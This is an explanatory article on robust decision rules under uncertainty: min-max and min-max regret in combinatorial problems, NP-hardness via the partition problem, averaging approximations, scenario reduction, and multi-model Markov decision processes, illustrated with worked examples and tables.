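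The town has little room for compromise either. On the same scale, plan B scores 100 per cent for both kinds of regret but only 50 per cent for its lowest payoff, which is 20 against plan A's 40. Plans A and C score 49 per cent for ordinary regret, and plan D scores 0 on two of the aims. A lottery with about a 21 per cent chance of plan A and a 79 per cent chance of plan B would score at least 60 per cent on all three aims, with each score measured against the best lottery for that aim.

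### Options made of many parts

The town's council can choose from a list of four options, but a delivery firm choosing a route, or a fund choosing which projects to support, has to build each option from smaller parts. Six projects can form 64 sets, and 60 projects can form more than a billion billion.

Let x be a feasible combination, c_s(x) its total cost in scenario s, and c_s* the lowest cost that any feasible combination has in that scenario. With K listed scenarios, the two problems are

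min over x of [ max over s of c_s(x) ]

for min-max, and

min over x of [ max over s of ( c_s(x) − c_s* ) ]

for min-max regret. Aissi, Bazgan and Vanderpooten, in *Min-max and min-max regret versions of combinatorial optimization problems*, illustrate them with an investor who has 12 units of money and six possible projects. The projects cost 3, 5, 2, 4, 5 and 3 units, and their profits depend on which of three scenarios occurs. Because the results are profits, the worst-case rule is maximin.

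| Projects funded | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Lowest profit | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 (best in scenario 1) | 17 | 10 | 12 | 10 | 7 |
| 3, 5, 6 (best in scenario 2) | 11 | 17 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| 2, 3, 4 (best in scenario 3) | 16 | 9 | 13 | 9 | 8 |
| 2, 4, 6 | 15 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 5 |
| 1, 3, 4, 6 | 16 | 14 | 12 | 12 | 3 |
| 2, 3, 5 | 15 | 15 | 11 | 11 | 2 |

Solving the problem separately for each of the three scenarios and keeping the best answer would find neither the maximin choice nor the minimax regret choice. Minimax regret selects projects 2, 3 and 5. Aissi and colleagues give projects 2, 4 and 6 as the maximin choice. But projects 1, 3, 4 and 6 also fit the budget and guarantee 12, and they earn more in the other two scenarios, so the published choice is dominated.

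Such ties are easy to miss when there are too many options to list, because a computer may stop at the first combination with the best guarantee. In *Robust discrete optimization under discrete and interval uncertainty*, Kasperski and Zieliński consider this perhaps the most serious drawback of the worst-case rule. The investor can avoid it with a second calculation that finds the highest average profit among the combinations that guarantee 12.

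### Two scenarios can make an easy problem hard

Computers can quickly find the shortest route across a large road network when the travel times are known. With just two scenarios for those times, both the min-max and min-max regret versions of this problem are NP-hard.

For example, a driver has four stages to cover, each with a northern and a southern road of equal length. If it snows in the north, the northern roads take 3, 5, 8 and 10 extra minutes, and the southern roads are clear. If it snows in the south, the southern roads have the same delays, and the northern roads are clear. With a reliable forecast, the driver takes the clear road at each stage.

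Without a forecast, every route divides the 26 minutes of possible delay between the two scenarios. The worst case is therefore at least 13 minutes, and the driver can achieve 13 only by splitting the four delays into two groups with equal sums. Since 3 and 10 add up to 13, as do 5 and 8, the driver can do this by going north on the first and last stages and south on the other two.

With hundreds of stages and large numbers, deciding whether such a split exists is the *partition problem*, which is NP-hard. A fast method for the two-scenario route problem would also solve the partition problem, so the route problem is NP-hard too. The same trip proves this for min-max regret. The best route in each scenario has no delay, so a route's regret equals its delay.

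Similar proofs cover many other tasks. One example, from Lendl's lecture slides *Regret Robustness with Discrete Uncertainty*, is connecting all the points of a network as cheaply as possible. Under min-max regret, this is NP-hard with two scenarios, even if the network is a grid with two rows.

How closely an NP-hard route problem can be approximated in practice depends on the number of scenarios. If the number is small and fixed, existing methods can find a route as close to the optimum as the planner wishes in a reasonable time. But their running time grows exponentially with the number of scenarios, which Kasperski and Zieliński say limits their practical use. If there can be any number of scenarios, then under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient method can guarantee a route whose worst-case cost is within a fixed multiple of the minimum.

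### Solving for the average scenario

A planner can avoid most of this difficulty by averaging each part's cost over the scenarios and solving the ordinary problem once. If costs are never negative, the worst-case cost of the result is at most K times the min-max optimum. Let x′ be the combination with the lowest average cost and x* the min-max choice. Then

max over s of c_s(x′) ≤ sum over s of c_s(x′) ≤ sum over s of c_s(x*) ≤ K × max over s of c_s(x*)

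The first step holds because one cost cannot exceed a sum that includes it. The second holds because x′ has the lowest average and therefore the lowest sum. The third holds because each of the K costs of x* is at most the largest.

The bound can be nearly exact. Suppose there are 10 scenarios, and one option costs $10 in one of them and nothing in the others, while a second costs $1.01 in all of them. The first has the lower average, $1, but its worst case is almost 10 times as high. With 400 scenarios, as in the Bureau of Reclamation's list of river flows, the bound would be a factor of 400, which is almost worthless as a guarantee.

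The planner can often get a much better guarantee from the computed costs, because the lowest average cost is a lower limit on the min-max optimum. In Sniedovich's example of protection against natural disasters, low protection has the lowest average cost, $6 million, and a worst case of $15 million. Its worst case is therefore at most 2.5 times the optimum, compared with the general bound of 5 for five scenarios. The optimum is $12 million, so the actual ratio is 1.25.

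No such bound holds for maximin with payoffs. The town's plan D has the highest average payoff, but its lowest payoff is 0, and no multiple of 0 reaches plan A's lowest payoff of 40.

Softer rules can be easier to compute as well as less cautious. Kasperski and Zieliński describe a shortcut for ordered weighted averages of costs, provided that the weights never increase from the highest cost to the lowest. Its solution is within a factor of Kw of the optimum, where K is the number of scenarios and w is the weight on the highest cost. For a rule that puts weight λ on the mean cost and 1 − λ on the worst, that factor is λ + (1 − λ)K. With 10 scenarios and λ at one half, it is 5.5, compared with 10 for min-max and 1 for the plain average. Softness doesn't help if the rule breaks the condition on the weights. For example, no efficient method can guarantee a useful approximation when the rule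 ranks routes by their median cost over a long list of scenarios.

### What regret adds to the work

To calculate regrets, a computer must first find the best combination in every scenario. For a road network with 400 scenarios, that means 400 quick searches. If the ordinary problem is hard, as when an investor chooses among hundreds of projects, even checking the regret of one proposed combination can be hard. Kasperski and Zieliński point out that no efficient method can guarantee an approximate answer in such cases, because a combination with zero regret would have to be optimal in every scenario, and finding one would solve the original problem.

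When the ordinary problem is easy, averaging the scenarios also gives a solution whose maximum regret is at most K times the minimum. For a route planner, another common shortcut is to give each road its longest travel time from any scenario and find the shortest route using those times. Aissi and colleagues prove that this route's worst-case time is at most K times the minimum. But its regret can be enormous even when another route has no regret in any scenario, because the shortcut combines delays that never occur together.

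The difference in difficulty between min-max and min-max regret is larger when the planner knows only a range for each cost and the costs vary independently. Min-max is then no harder than the ordinary problem, because every option does worst when all costs are at their upper limits. Regret has no single worst scenario, because a route's regret is largest when its own roads are as slow as possible and all the others are as fast as possible. Finding the route with the smallest maximum regret is NP-hard, but solving the ordinary problem with each cost set to the middle of its range gives a route whose maximum regret is at most twice the minimum.

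Randomising removes much of the difficulty, as Mastin and colleagues showed, if a lottery is acceptable.

### Shortening the list of scenarios

Using fewer scenarios also saves work. *Problem-Driven Scenario Reduction and Scenario Approximation for Robust Optimization* (Fairbrother, Goerigk and Khosravi, 2024) distinguishes two ways to do this for min-max problems. *Scenario reduction* removes scenarios without changing the highest cost of any feasible option. *Scenario approximation* replaces the list with a shorter one of a chosen length and limits the resulting error.

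The simplest test removes a scenario if every part is at least as bad in some other scenario. Fairbrother and colleagues improve on this mainly by considering which combinations of parts are possible. Suppose a bridge and its access road have delays of 5 and 1 minutes in one scenario and 3 and 2 in another, and the scenarios are otherwise the same. Neither scenario is worse for both roads, so the simplest test keeps both. But the access road leads only to the bridge, so every route uses both roads or neither. Their combined delay is 6 minutes in the first scenario and 5 in the second, so the planner can drop the second.

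A stronger test checks that each route has a remaining scenario at least as bad for it as the one removed, and this scenario can differ between routes. The test can shorten the list further but takes more work. Deciding whether a list can shrink to a given length is itself NP-hard, so reduction is most worthwhile when the planner will use the shorter list many times, for example to plan routes between many pairs of cities. In computer experiments, Fairbrother and colleagues obtained better short lists than those from earlier methods that ignored the feasible options or from K-means, which groups similar scenarios.

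A list of scenarios shortened for one rule may give the wrong choice under another. The town needs only scenario 1 to apply maximin, but under minimax regret it would choose plan A from that scenario alone and plan B from the full list.

### One unknown model over many steps

Many large problems involve a series of decisions, which a *Markov decision process* describes step by step. At each step, the system is in some state, such as a low or full reservoir, and the chooser takes an action. A model gives the reward and the probability of each possible next state.

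With one known model, planners use *dynamic programming*. They find the best action for each state at the last step, then use those results to find the best actions at the step before, and so on back to the start. This works because the best action depends only on the present state, not on how the system reached it.

Taking the worst case one year at a time can lead to the wrong choice when the planner has several candidate models and one of them is true throughout. Suppose there are two models and two years. Policy P yields 10 points in the first year and 0 in the second if model 1 is true, and the reverse if model 2 is true. Policy Q yields 4 points each year under both models. Over the two years, P always yields 10 and Q always yields 8, so maximin should choose P. A planner who takes the worst case separately for each year gives P a score of 0 each year and chooses Q. That calculation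 assumes the true model can change between the years, which cannot happen here.

Averaging the models causes a similar mistake. Suppose the chance that a pump keeps working each year is either 90 or 10 per cent, and the two figures are equally likely to be correct. The chance that it works for three years is 36.5 per cent, but a planner who uses the average annual figure of 50 per cent gets only 12.5 per cent.

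Su and Petrik (2023), in *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming*, study policies that maximise the average result over a weighted list of models. An earlier method keeps the models separate but uses their starting weights at every step. Su and Petrik object to this because reaching a state is itself evidence about which model is true.

Suppose a town gives equal weight to a wet and a dry model of its river. The chance that the reservoir is low after a year is 10 per cent under the wet model and 90 per cent under the dry one. At that point, restricting water use scores 50 points under both models, while doing nothing scores 100 under the wet model and 10 under the dry one. With equal weights, doing nothing has the higher expected score, at 55 points. But if the reservoir is low, the dry model becomes 90 per cent likely, and the expected score for doing nothing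 falls to 19, well below the 50 for restricting use.

The planner can't correct the weights while working backwards, because the chance of reaching a low reservoir also depends on earlier actions, which the planner has not yet chosen. Su and Petrik's algorithm starts with a complete policy, calculates the probability of each combination of model and state under that policy, and uses these probabilities as weights in a backward pass. It repeats both steps until the policy stops improving. The average result never gets worse, but the algorithm can miss a better policy that requires changes in two states at once. Finding the best policy of this kind is NP-hard.

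The researchers tested the policies on models they had not used to compute them. The table shows the average results, where higher is better. The last column is for a planner who knows the true model.

| Problem | Adjusted weights | Starting weights | One averaged model | True model known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River swimming | 204 | 203 | 201 | 210 |
| Pest control | −361 | −542 | −704 | −168 |
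| Pest control, fewer models | −1,067 | −1,915 | −2,147 | −882 |
| Stock control | 323 | 323 | 323 | 332 |
| HIV treatment (thousands) | 42 | 42 | 42 | 53 |

Adjusting the weights reduced losses by a third or more in pest control, but made almost no difference elsewhere. It took two to six times as long as the earlier method in the pest problems, but the improvement justifies the extra time. All these policies depend only on the present state and the time. Using the whole history could in principle reveal more about the true model, but the history-based methods in the test mostly did worse or took too long to finish.

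Softer rules have a deeper problem when decisions are made in sequence. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) treats the unknown model as a random draw and considers rules that score a policy by the distribution of its results across the possible models. It proves that, under fairly general conditions, dynamic programming can work for only three of these rules: the worst case, the best case and the average. That excludes CVaR, percentile criteria and the mean-worst mix with λ strictly between 0 and 1.

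The three remaining rules need further assumptions. The worst-case rule requires uncertainty about what happens in one state to be independent of uncertainty about the others, which is a form of the rectangularity condition that Ellsberg's urn fails. The condition also fails for policies P and Q, because the same unknown model determines the results in both years. Planners can optimise the average efficiently if a new model is drawn at each step, but the problem is NP-hard if one model holds throughout.

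Benyamine and colleagues mention several ways around the limit. A planner can add a record of past results to the description of each state, or search directly for a better policy without working backwards. A planner can also apply a soft rule separately at each step, which makes dynamic programming possible again but no longer optimises the balance between the average and worst results of the whole policy.
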